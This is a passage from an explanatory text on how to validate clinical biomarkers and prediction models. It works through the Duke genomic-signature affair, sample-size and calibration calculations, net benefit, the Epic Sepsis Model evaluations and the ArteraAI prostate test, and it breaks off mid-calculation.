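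By then, Duke was running three trials that used the signatures to help choose patients' chemotherapy. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) requested after the affair, reports that the trials planned to enrol 467 people with breast or lung cancer and had enrolled 127 by July 2010. One used the cisplatin signature in advanced lung cancer, although the team had reported no test of it on patients' lung tumours. Another used the pemetrexed signature, which Potti had described to the NCI in 2008 as "probably a little bit premature" for that purpose.

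Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a new report showing that all the validation samples in newly posted data had the wrong labels. University leaders withheld the report from the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings, but they judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed". Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

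The NCI then obtained the data and code for the cisplatin signature and could not reproduce the results. In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the NCI's director, and Duke suspended the trials again. That autumn, Duke told the NCI that several validation datasets were corrupted. In one set of 133 breast-cancer patients, used to validate the doxorubicin signature, the outcomes of 12 responders and 12 non-responders were reversed, so the totals still matched the original data. The signature appeared to work with the wrong outcomes, but the correct ones did not support it. Duke had ended all three trials by February 2011, and journals retracted the main papers.

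The Institute of Medicine called the lack of a locked model a serious flaw. The Duke team had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so its two validations tested different biomarkers. Locking the model would not by itself have corrected a swapped label, but if the Duke team had sent predictions from a locked model to an outside group that held the outcomes, a signature that was useless or had swapped labels would have failed before it influenced anyone's treatment.

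The Institute of Medicine's 2012 recommendations say that researchers should confirm a locked test on independent samples, if possible without access to the outcomes until they have applied it, and share the data and code so that others can check the work. A certified clinical laboratory should then validate both the measurement and the computation. The recommendations draw a "bright line" before any trial that evaluates the test's clinical use, after which investigators should not change the test without amending the protocol and consulting the FDA. A substantial change may mean restarting the study.

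### Enrolling the patients doctors will actually see

The safest way to choose patients is to enrol everyone who meets the entry criteria, in the order they arrive. Many biomarker studies instead compare people who have a clear diagnosis with healthy volunteers. This case-control design usually makes a score look too accurate because it leaves out the patients who are hardest to classify.

Suppose a cancer score detects 90% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. It is negative in 98% of healthy volunteers, but in only 80% of people who have similar symptoms from another disease. The case-control study recruits mostly advanced cases and uses healthy volunteers as controls, whereas the clinic sees mostly early cases and all its patients have symptoms.

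| | Case-control study | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that are advanced | 75% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| People without cancer | Healthy volunteers | Patients with similar symptoms |
| Specificity | 98% | 80% |

If 100 of 1,000 clinic patients have cancer, the clinic would expect 80 true positives and 18 false positives based on the study's figures, a positive predictive value of 82%. It will see 60 true positives and 180 false positives, a positive predictive value of 25%. The algorithm, its cut-off and its accuracy for each type of patient are the same in both columns. A larger case-control study would only estimate the wrong figures more precisely.

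The design is still useful early on, when a team wants to know cheaply whether a marker deserves further work. Stored samples can also provide a fair test if they come from a cohort that enrolled the kind of patients the marker is intended for. Chen and colleagues accept such a "prospective-retrospective" study when a fully prospective study is not feasible, provided the team decides how to sample the archive before unmasking it.

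### Blinding and the reference standard

The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the disease, such as a biopsy. It has to be independent of the score, with blinding in both directions. Staff who compute the score should not know the diagnosis, since they might rerun a sample whose result looks wrong. Pathologists should not know the score, since they may look harder for cancer when it is high, or diagnose it in a doubtful case.

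All patients should get the reference standard, whatever their score. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, of whom 80 score positive and 20 negative. If doctors biopsy every positive patient but only one in ten of the negative ones, they will find 80 cancers in the first group and about two in the second. The sensitivity will appear to be 80 of 82, or 98%, when it is really 80%. If biopsying every low-risk patient would be wrong, the team can follow these patients for a year or more to see whether cancer appears. Alternatively, it can biopsy a random tenth of the negative patients and count each cancer found there ten times.

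### Counting failed tests and missing data

Many algorithms begin with a quality check that rejects cases such as clotted samples and blurred images. Like discarding poor slides, this can inflate the published accuracy. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the rejected cases in a separate row and calculating a worst case that counts them all as errors.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
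| Score positive | 81 | 85 |
| Score negative | 9 | 765 |
| No result | 10 | 50 |

Among patients with a result, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If every missing result is counted as wrong, they fall to 81% and 85%. Ten of the 60 patients without a result (17%) have the disease, compared with 10% of all patients in the study, so a hospital should not treat a missing result as a negative one.

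A validation study should also plan for missing predictors and lost follow-up. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculate that a study that needs 949 patients with complete data should recruit 999 to allow for a 5% loss. The extra patients restore precision but do not remove the bias that arises if the sickest patients drop out.

### How many patients the observed-to-expected ratio needs

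The simplest check of calibration is the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E), where 1 means the model predicts the right number overall. In n patients with an outcome frequency of p, the expected count is np and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the count, which is approximately the standard error (SE) of the logarithm of O/E:

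SE = √[(1 − p)/(np)], so n = (1 − p)/(p × SE²).

If 5% of patients have the outcome and the team wants an SE of 0.10, it needs 0.95/(0.05 × 0.01) = 1,900 patients, of whom about 95 will have the outcome. The 95% confidence interval for a ratio of 1 runs from e^(−0.196) to e^(0.196), or 0.82 to 1.22. If the model predicts an average risk of 5%, the true average could plausibly be from 4.1% to 6.1%.

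| Outcome frequency | Patients needed for an SE of 0.10 | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 95 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

For rare outcomes, the number of cases determines the precision, and adding patients helps mainly by adding cases. The last row shows why the same SE doesn't suit every study. When half the patients have the outcome, an interval of 0.82 to 1.22 covers true risks from 41% to 61%, which is too wide for most purposes. Halving the SE requires four times as many patients.

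### How many patients the AUC needs

The standard error of an AUC, written A, depends on the number of patients with the outcome (n₁) and without it (n₂). A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₂),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one without it. Q₂ estimates the chance that one patient with the outcome scores higher than two without it.

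The formula can check an example in the ESMO requirements for AI-based biomarkers. Aldea and colleagues imagine an investigator who wants a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05, and they state that 2,750 patients with 550 events would give ±0.047. They do not state the AUC they assumed. For an AUC of 0.80, the calculation is as follows:

1. There are 550 patients with the outcome and 2,200 without it.
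2. Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711.
3. SE² is 171.2/1,210,000, or 0.000141, so the SE is 0.0119.
4. The interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.0119, or 0.80 ± 0.023.

The full width of this interval is 0.047, so the published figure is probably the full width rather than the distance on either side. A different AUC would not explain the figure, because with these numbers the formula never gives more than about ±0.027 for any AUC from 0.5 upwards. The mistake makes the study larger than necessary, which is safe but could be expensive. For an interval of ±0.05 at an AUC of 0.80, about 600 patients with 120 events are enough, less than a quarter of the number in the example.

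### Calibration slope and net benefit usually need more

A study large enough to estimate the AUC can still be too small to check whether the predicted risks are accurate. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating a separate sample size for each performance measure and using the largest. They illustrate this with the ISARIC 4C model for COVID-19, assuming that 43% of patients deteriorate and that the AUC is 0.77. They use Newcombe's formula for the AUC.

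| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit at a 30% risk threshold | 0.20 | 407 | 175 |
| O/E | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |

Estimating the calibration slope (b in the recalibration equation) requires the most patients because the team has to compare predicted and observed risks across the whole range. The slope is even harder to estimate if the new patients' predicted risks are close together, just as it is hard to fit a line to tightly clustered points. Narrowing the target width from 0.30 to 0.20 would raise the requirement to 2,137 patients. Riley and colleagues doubt that the larger sample is worthwhile, because it makes the calibration curve only slightly more precise.

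Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with the false positives weighted by their harm, divided by the number of patients tested. The standardised version divides this by the outcome frequency, so its maximum is 1. Riley and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, including enough patients for the confidence interval to exclude zero, which is the net benefit of treating nobody.

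A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. In the COVID-19 example, 100 events correspond to 233 patients. In simulated studies of that size, the observed risk at a given prediction varied by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. The rule is even less adequate when the outcome is rare. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* that validating a model of mechanical heart-valve failure, which affects 1.8% of patients, requires 9,835 patients with 177 events. The calibration slope again determines this number. Estimating net benefit at a risk threshold of 8% requires 6,443 patients.

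These formulas suit scores that predict a risk. If a test reports only "positive" or "negative", the team can base the sample size on sensitivity and specificity instead. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 people with the disease, which means enrolling about 2,460 consecutive patients if 10% have it.

### Subgroups need their own numbers

A study that is large enough overall can still give very imprecise estimates for a small group within it. Suppose 190 of the 1,900 patients in the first calculation have a particular ancestry, and 5% of them, nine or ten patients, have the outcome. The SE of the log ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.32, and the interval for O/E widens to 0.54–1.86, so the model could be predicting almost twice as many cases as occur in this group or only about half as many. To measure calibration as precisely in this group as in the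 whole cohort, the team would need 1,900 patients from it, which means enrolling 19,000 consecutive patients.

A non-significant difference in performance between two groups does not show that a score works equally well in both, though researchers often treat it as evidence that it does. Suppose the score detects 340 of 400 cancers in the larger group (85%) and 14 of 20 in the smaller one (70%). The difference is not significant (p is about 0.15), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 points in favour of the smaller group to 35 points against it. If the true difference were 15 points, a study of this size would find no significant difference about 70% of the time.

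To support a claim of similar performance, the team must decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. If the true sensitivity is 85% in both groups, ruling out a 10-point deficit with 80% power takes about 200 people with the disease in each group. Ruling out a 5-point deficit takes about 800.

No study can do this for every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, four ancestry groups, three age bands and two scanners make 48 combinations, so 95 cases would leave about two in each. The team therefore has to choose in advance the few groups in which a failure is most plausible or would do the most harm. It can recruit extra patients from those groups, as long as it weights them back to their normal share when calculating the overall result.

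Devices are easier to compare than patient groups, because a laboratory can scan the same slides on each device. Comparing performance by sex, ancestry or age requires different patients in each group. If a study cannot recruit enough patients from one of these groups, it should report the wide confidence interval and state that performance in that group remains uncertain.

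## When is a statistically significant biomarker useful for a decision?

A large validation study can detect differences too small to help a doctor. Suppose researchers measure a marker in 1,000 people with a disease and 1,000 without it, and the two averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations.

1. The standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations.
2. The observed difference is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.000008.
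3. If the marker follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, the AUC is Φ(0.2/√2), or 0.56.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but the marker is barely better than guessing. A cut-off that 10% of controls exceed would identify only 14% of cases. An AUC of 0.80 would require the group averages to be 1.19 standard deviations apart, and a study with about 35 people in each group would then give a similarly small p-value. Readers therefore cannot tell from the p-value alone whether a result comes from a weak marker in a large study or a strong marker in a small one.

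Odds ratios can mislead readers in the same way. For a marker that is either positive or negative, the odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in cases divided by the odds in controls. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, write it in terms of the true-positive fraction (TPF, the sensitivity) and the false-positive fraction (FPF):

odds ratio = TPF/(1 − TPF) × (1 − FPF)/FPF.

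A marker that is positive in 10% of controls and has an odds ratio of 3 detects only 25% of cases, even though epidemiologists consider an odds ratio of 3 strong. Oestrogen replacement therapy has roughly that odds ratio for cancer of the womb lining.

| Odds ratio | Cases found if 10% of controls test positive | Controls who test positive if the marker finds 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 73% |
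| 3 | 25% | 57% |
| 10 | 53% | 29% |
| 36 | 80% | 10% |

According to *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, genetic studies rarely if ever find odds ratios large enough for good classification. Replicating an odds ratio of 1.5 in a second study does not make the marker any better at separating patients.

### What a marker adds to existing information

Even a marker that separates patients well may add little to what doctors already know. Pepe and colleagues give an example with two blood proteins, CA-19-9 and CA-125, in pancreatic cancer. After they accounted for CA-19-9, CA-125 was still associated with the cancer (odds ratio 2.54, p = 0.002). But at a false-positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of the cancers, and the two proteins together detected 71%.

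The apparent gain also depends on the quality of the existing model. If two independent scores follow normal curves with equal spread in cases and controls, the best combination separates the groups by √(d₁² + d₂²) standard deviations, where d₁ and d₂ are the separations of the two scores. A new marker with a separation of 0.5 has an AUC of 0.64 on its own. Adding it to a poor model with an AUC of 0.60 raises the AUC to 0.67, but adding it to a good model with an AUC of 0.80 raises the AUC only to 0.82. A developer who wants an impressive result can therefore choose a poor model for comparison. In practice, the gain is often even smaller because new markers tend to carry some of the same information as old ones. Many of the breast-cancer signatures, for example, mostly tracked how fast the tumour's cells were dividing.

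*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem in heart surgery, where surgeons already use EuroSCORE II to predict deaths. In a national database of more than 220,000 adults, machine-learning models had an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.82 for EuroSCORE II. The models were no better calibrated, and the researchers who ran the comparison judged the clinical impact modest.

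EuroSCORE II substantially underestimates deaths after surgery for a torn aorta, so outperforming it in those patients is weak evidence that a new model is useful. GERAADA, a score designed for this surgery, is a harder and fairer comparator. Magouliotis and colleagues also point out that some new models use measurements taken during or after the operation. A surgeon cannot use such a model to decide whether to operate.

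A fair test applies the new and old models to the same external patients, using only information available when the doctor must decide. If the team has fitted or recalibrated the new model to local data, it should do the same for the old one. Otherwise, the new model may perform better only because its average predicted risk matches the actual average at that hospital.

### The dispute over net reclassification improvement

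Because even useful markers often raise the AUC only slightly, Pencina and colleagues proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI) in 2008. It counts how many patients move to a higher or lower risk category when researchers add a marker. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, give the definition:

NRI = (share of cases moving up − share moving down) + (share of controls moving down − share moving up).

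Suppose 1,000 patients include 100 cases, and doctors treat everyone in the high-risk category. A new marker moves 15 cases into that category and 5 out of it, and it moves 90 controls in and 45 out. The net reclassification improvement (NRI) is 10/100 − 45/900, or +0.05, an apparent improvement. Doctors would treat 10 more cases and 45 more controls. If they accept at most four unnecessary treatments for each additional case treated, the 10 cases justify only 40, so the new marker makes decisions slightly worse. The NRI is still positive because it gives the two percentages equal weight. With 100 cases and 900 controls, that amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments per additional case treated, whatever the treatment is.

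A second version, the continuous NRI, has no categories and counts every rise or fall in predicted risk, however small. Enserro and Miller describe work by Kerr and colleagues showing that it can be large even for a marker that carries no information. Hilden and Gerds showed that a badly calibrated model can have a better NRI. Leening and colleagues replied that the example did not apply, because standard fitting methods automatically make the average predicted risk correct. That is true in the data used to fit the model, but nobody refits the model in an external validation, so its average predicted risk can easily be wrong and Hilden and Gerds's objection still applies.

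Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call the net reclassification improvement (NRI) invalid because it is "improper", meaning that a model with wrong risks can be expected to score better than one with the correct risks. The measure has been popular nonetheless. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* examined heart-disease studies and found that about two-thirds drew strong conclusions from their NRI. Many did not report the results separately for cases and controls.

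*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* makes a reasonable case for keeping the reclassification table, which shows how many patients change risk category. The table is useful if researchers choose categories in advance that correspond to real treatment decisions, and check that the new risk estimates are accurate. Most of the criticism is about combining the changes into a single number, and a table that lists cases and controls separately avoids this.

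### How wrong risks misdirect treatment

Doctors often treat patients whose risk exceeds a fixed level, so a model that ranks patients well can still lead to the wrong treatment if its risk estimates are too high or too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict heart disease and stroke over ten years, using other researchers' tests on 2 million people in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A health service that chose the model with the higher AUC would treat nearly twice as many men, many of them at a true risk below 20%.

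The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) measures calibration in the large, which is whether the average predicted risk is right. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme (below 1) or too close together (above 1). Researchers can also plot the observed frequency against the predicted risk, either by dividing the patients into groups, often tenths, or by drawing a smooth curve. On this calibration plot, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis, perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and points above it mean the model underestimates the risk.

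A model can have an ideal O/E and a poor calibration slope. Suppose it assigns a 5% risk to half the patients and 35% to the other half, but the true risks are 12% and 28%. The predicted and true risks both average 20%, so O/E is 1. On the log-odds scale, the two predictions are 2.33 apart and the true risks only 1.05 apart, so the slope is 1.05/2.33, or 0.45. If doctors should treat anyone with a risk of 10% or more, they should treat all of these patients, but using the model they would leave half untreated.

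The calibration plot is more informative than the O/E ratio or the calibration slope, because a model with ideal values for both can still be wrong over part of the range of predictions. Some researchers use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test instead, which gives only a p-value. A badly calibrated model can easily pass this test in a small study, and a model with only trivial errors can fail it in a very large one.

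The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues illustrates these checks with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women who had surgery, 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.91 and the calibration slope 0.93, both good results. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, and almost the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal. The harm from this depends on where doctors set the cut-off. If they operate more extensively at a predicted risk of 10% or more, a woman with a true risk of 80% and a predicted risk of 60% will still get the right operation, despite being given the wrong risk. A woman with a true risk of 12% and a predicted risk of 8% may get the wrong operation.

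### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit combines these considerations by asking how good the resulting decisions are. Let t be the risk at which a doctor would just be willing to act. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease and H the harm of acting on one who does not. At a risk of exactly t, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H/B = t/(1 − t).

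A doctor who would act at a 10% risk therefore considers an unnecessary intervention one-ninth as bad as a missed case. Net benefit uses this ratio to weight the false positives. With TP true positives and FP false positives among n patients, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody has a net benefit of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), where p is the share of patients with the disease and t is the lowest predicted risk at which a patient would be treated. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both.

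At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 did not. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443, compared with 0.428 for performing the more extensive operation on everyone, an advantage of about 14 true positives per 1,000 women. The model was useful despite its miscalibration. It had a higher net benefit than both simple policies at every t from 5% to 40%, a range based on discussions with clinicians in several countries.

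A decision curve plots net benefit against t for the model and both simple policies. Readers should check which line is highest over the values of t that doctors consider reasonable for the decision, and ignore the rest of the plot. Researchers need to set that range on clinical grounds before they see the curve. A common alternative is to choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but this treats the two as equally important, and for most medical decisions they are not.

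Rearranging the formula gives two simple checks for a test with a fixed cut-off:

- It beats treating nobody if the positive predictive value is above t.
- It beats treating everybody if the share of patients with the disease among those who test negative is below t.

The badly calibrated model with predicted risks of 5% and 35% fails the second check at a t of 10%, because 12% of the patients it labels low risk have the disease. Its net benefit is 0.100, compared with 0.111 for treating everybody, so doctors would do better without it. No AUC guarantees that a model will pass these checks, so Van Calster and colleagues reject the idea that a model is useful once its AUC exceeds some value.

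### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic sells the electronic record system that many US hospitals use, and its sepsis model calculates a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). In a sample this large, an AUC that far above the 0.5 expected by chance is highly statistically significant.

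At an alert level of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. Of these, 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not, so the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. At a t of 10%, the net benefit is

843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 1/9 = 0.0219 − 0.0177 = 0.0042,

or about 4 true positives per 1,000 hospitalisations. The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 for other values of t.

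| Risk at which staff would act (t) | Act on alerts | Act on every patient | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| 8% | 8 | −15 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | −37 | 0 |
| 15% | −6 | −98 | 0 |
| 20% | −18 | −167 | 0 |

Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of the flagged hospitalisations and in 5.4% of the others, so using the alert is better than intervening for everyone or for no one only if the risk threshold for intervening, t, lies between those figures. A threshold in that range could be reasonable if a nurse responds to an alert by spending a few minutes with the patient. The alert would be a poor basis for an intervention that doctors would normally reserve for patients with a 20% risk.

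Even the small gain at 10% is probably overstated, because the calculation assumes that nobody would have noticed the sepsis without the alert. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. If the other 660 count as neither a benefit nor a harm, the net benefit at a t of 10% falls from 4 to −13 per 1,000. This correction is rough because an alert might have helped some of the 660 in other ways, but it shows how much the result depends on what doctors already do.

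### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low alert level, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher level with fewer false alarms. Epic added that every hospital has to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

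The table above uses one fixed alert level. A hospital that acts only at a 20% risk could raise that level and might get a better net benefit. But the level used, 6, was within Epic's recommended range, and at a higher level the model would have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Changing the level also wouldn't improve the AUC, which was poor. The 183 patients are a potential benefit, but whether that benefit justifies 6,971 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes.

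Epic and the University of Michigan team also defined sepsis and its onset differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from a clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and ignored scores calculated after clinicians had responded. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

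Later studies of the first version confirm how much the definition of sepsis and the timing of predictions matter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The highest came from a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and the lowest from one whose AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when it used only predictions made before treatment began. A score that works only after doctors have started treatment cannot help them start earlier, so the Michigan team's approach to timing is the better test for an early-warning system.

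### Later evaluations of the revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same patients, and the new version did better at every site. For scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

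For each site, the team set the alert level that would find 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the net benefit calculated from their published figures.

| Health system | AUC | Share with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Net benefit per 1,000 at t = 10% | Net benefit per 1,000 at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 6 | −17 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 | 11 |
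| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 14 | 5 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 6 | 0 |

The score's AUC was highest at MetroHealth and lowest at Michigan, but its net benefit at a 10% risk threshold was the same at both. Sepsis was so rare at MetroHealth that even an excellent ranking of patients produced few true positives. The cutoff needed to find 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get very different results.

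Three features of the study could make the new version look better than it is. Staff saw the alerts and may have ordered more tests and antibiotics because of them, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders. The definition therefore also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, though an alert could help them most. The team also had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

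In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by running the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Restricting the analysis to scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics hardly changed the results. But the AUC for the definition on which they had trained the model fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

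The model was poorly calibrated, and its decision curve showed a benefit only at low values of t. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any alert level, so no level could justify an action that requires a 50% risk. The second version is clearly better than the first and probably useful for deciding whom to examine again, but it is much less suitable as the sole reason to start treatment. Even so, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

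### What net benefit leaves out

The net benefit formula does not include the cost of the test. A net benefit of 0.0042 means that a hospital has to score about 240 hospitalisations to gain the equivalent of one true positive with no false alarms. Scoring them is cheap if software uses existing records, but would cost about $120,000 if each score required a $500 blood test. If taking the sample can harm the patient, as with a biopsy, the team should subtract that harm from the net benefit.

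The formula also leaves out workload, because it counts the thousandth false alarm as no worse than the first. Staff have limited time and may start to ignore alerts. The Michigan calculation counts each hospitalisation once, but the score can cross the alert level repeatedly. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that if staff re-examined patients at every alert, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that begins within four hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make any of them more accurate.

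Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every positive result. If they respond to a random quarter of the alerts, the gain of 4 per 1,000 shrinks to 1. An alert that arrives after the doctor has decided still counts as a true positive, although it changes nothing. t can also vary between patients, since some may fear a missed cancer far more than an unnecessary operation and others may feel the opposite.

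Finally, the formula is valid only if acting on a true positive helps the patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients and still have good discrimination or calibration after deployment. For example, doctors might withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, and some of those patients might die as a result. Their deaths would make the predictions look accurate. Net benefit is calculated from the same recorded outcomes, so it cannot reveal the harm. Researchers need to compare patients treated with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

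## When does a biomarker need a prospective study or a randomised trial?

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to learn whether a biomarker improves care, but it can take more than a decade. Some claims need a trial, but a careful test on stored samples is enough for others. Randomised patients matter most when the claim is that a biomarker predicts who will benefit from a treatment.

### Testing whether a treatment effect differs

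To test a treatment-predictive claim, researchers have to compare treated with untreated patients in both the marker-positive and marker-negative groups. Random assignment removes a bias that makes ordinary hospital records a poor source for this comparison. Doctors tend to give extra drugs to patients with more dangerous tumours, so treated patients may do worse even if the drugs work.

Cancer trials usually report a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in treated patients divided by the rate in untreated ones. A ratio of 0.70 means the treatment lowers the rate by 30%. A test of interaction assesses whether chance could explain the difference between the hazard ratios in marker-positive and marker-negative patients. Hu and colleagues stress that this differs from testing whether the treatment effect is statistically significant in each group.

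An invented trial shows why. The treatment works equally well in both groups, but the marker-negative group is smaller.

| Group | Events | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-positive | 200 | 0.70 | 0.53–0.92 | 0.01 |
| Marker-negative | 50 | 0.70 | 0.40–1.22 | 0.21 |

The two hazard ratios are identical, so there is no sign of an interaction, and the second p-value is higher only because there were fewer events. It would be a mistake to conclude that only marker-positive patients benefit. This mistake is easy to make even when the groups are the same size. If the treatment works equally well in both groups and each has 80% power, one result will be significant and the other not in 32% of trials.

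If a biomarker splits patients into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' treatment effects is twice that of the overall effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many events to detect an interaction between biomarker and treatment as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Most trials enrol only enough patients to detect the overall effect.

The answer can also depend on whether the treatment effect is measured on a relative or an absolute scale. A drug that halves everyone's risk lowers a 20% risk by 10 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 2, so Hu and colleagues advise reporting both relative and absolute effects. A doctor might reasonably treat only the high-risk patients, and a prognostic score is enough to find them.

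### How the ArteraAI prostate test was built and tested

Men with prostate cancer that has not spread often have radiotherapy. Adding four months of hormone therapy, which blocks male hormones, lowers the average risk of metastasis, but it can cause hot flushes, loss of libido and muscle, and possibly heart problems. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases, so a test that identified which men need hormone therapy would be valuable.

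Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, describe such a test, which the US company Artera now sells. They built it from the stored biopsy slides of finished randomised trials:

1. A neural network learned to recognise tissue features from 2.5 million small image patches, without seeing any outcomes.
2. A second model combined those features with clinical data from 2,024 men and learned to estimate how much hormone therapy would reduce each man's risk of distant metastasis.
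3. The team classed a man as positive if his score was above the 67th percentile of the development scores, then locked the model.

In the second step, all the men who had radiotherapy alone came from one trial, and all those who also had hormone therapy came from another. The model could therefore have learned differences between the trials instead of the effects of hormone therapy, much as the gait model could use differences between sites. Cross-validation would not have exposed this.

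In the final test, which did not have that problem, the team applied the locked model to 1,594 men from RTOG 9408, a trial that had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

| | Positive (543 men) | Negative (1,051 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| Distant metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | 4.0% | 6.9% |
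| Hazard ratio for distant metastasis | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |
| Hazard ratio for death from prostate cancer | 0.28 (0.14–0.57) | 0.74 (0.45–1.22) |

In the preprint, Spratt and colleagues give an interaction p-value of 0.01 for metastasis. Anyone can check it from the published intervals:

1. The natural logarithms of the hazard ratios are −1.079 and −0.083.
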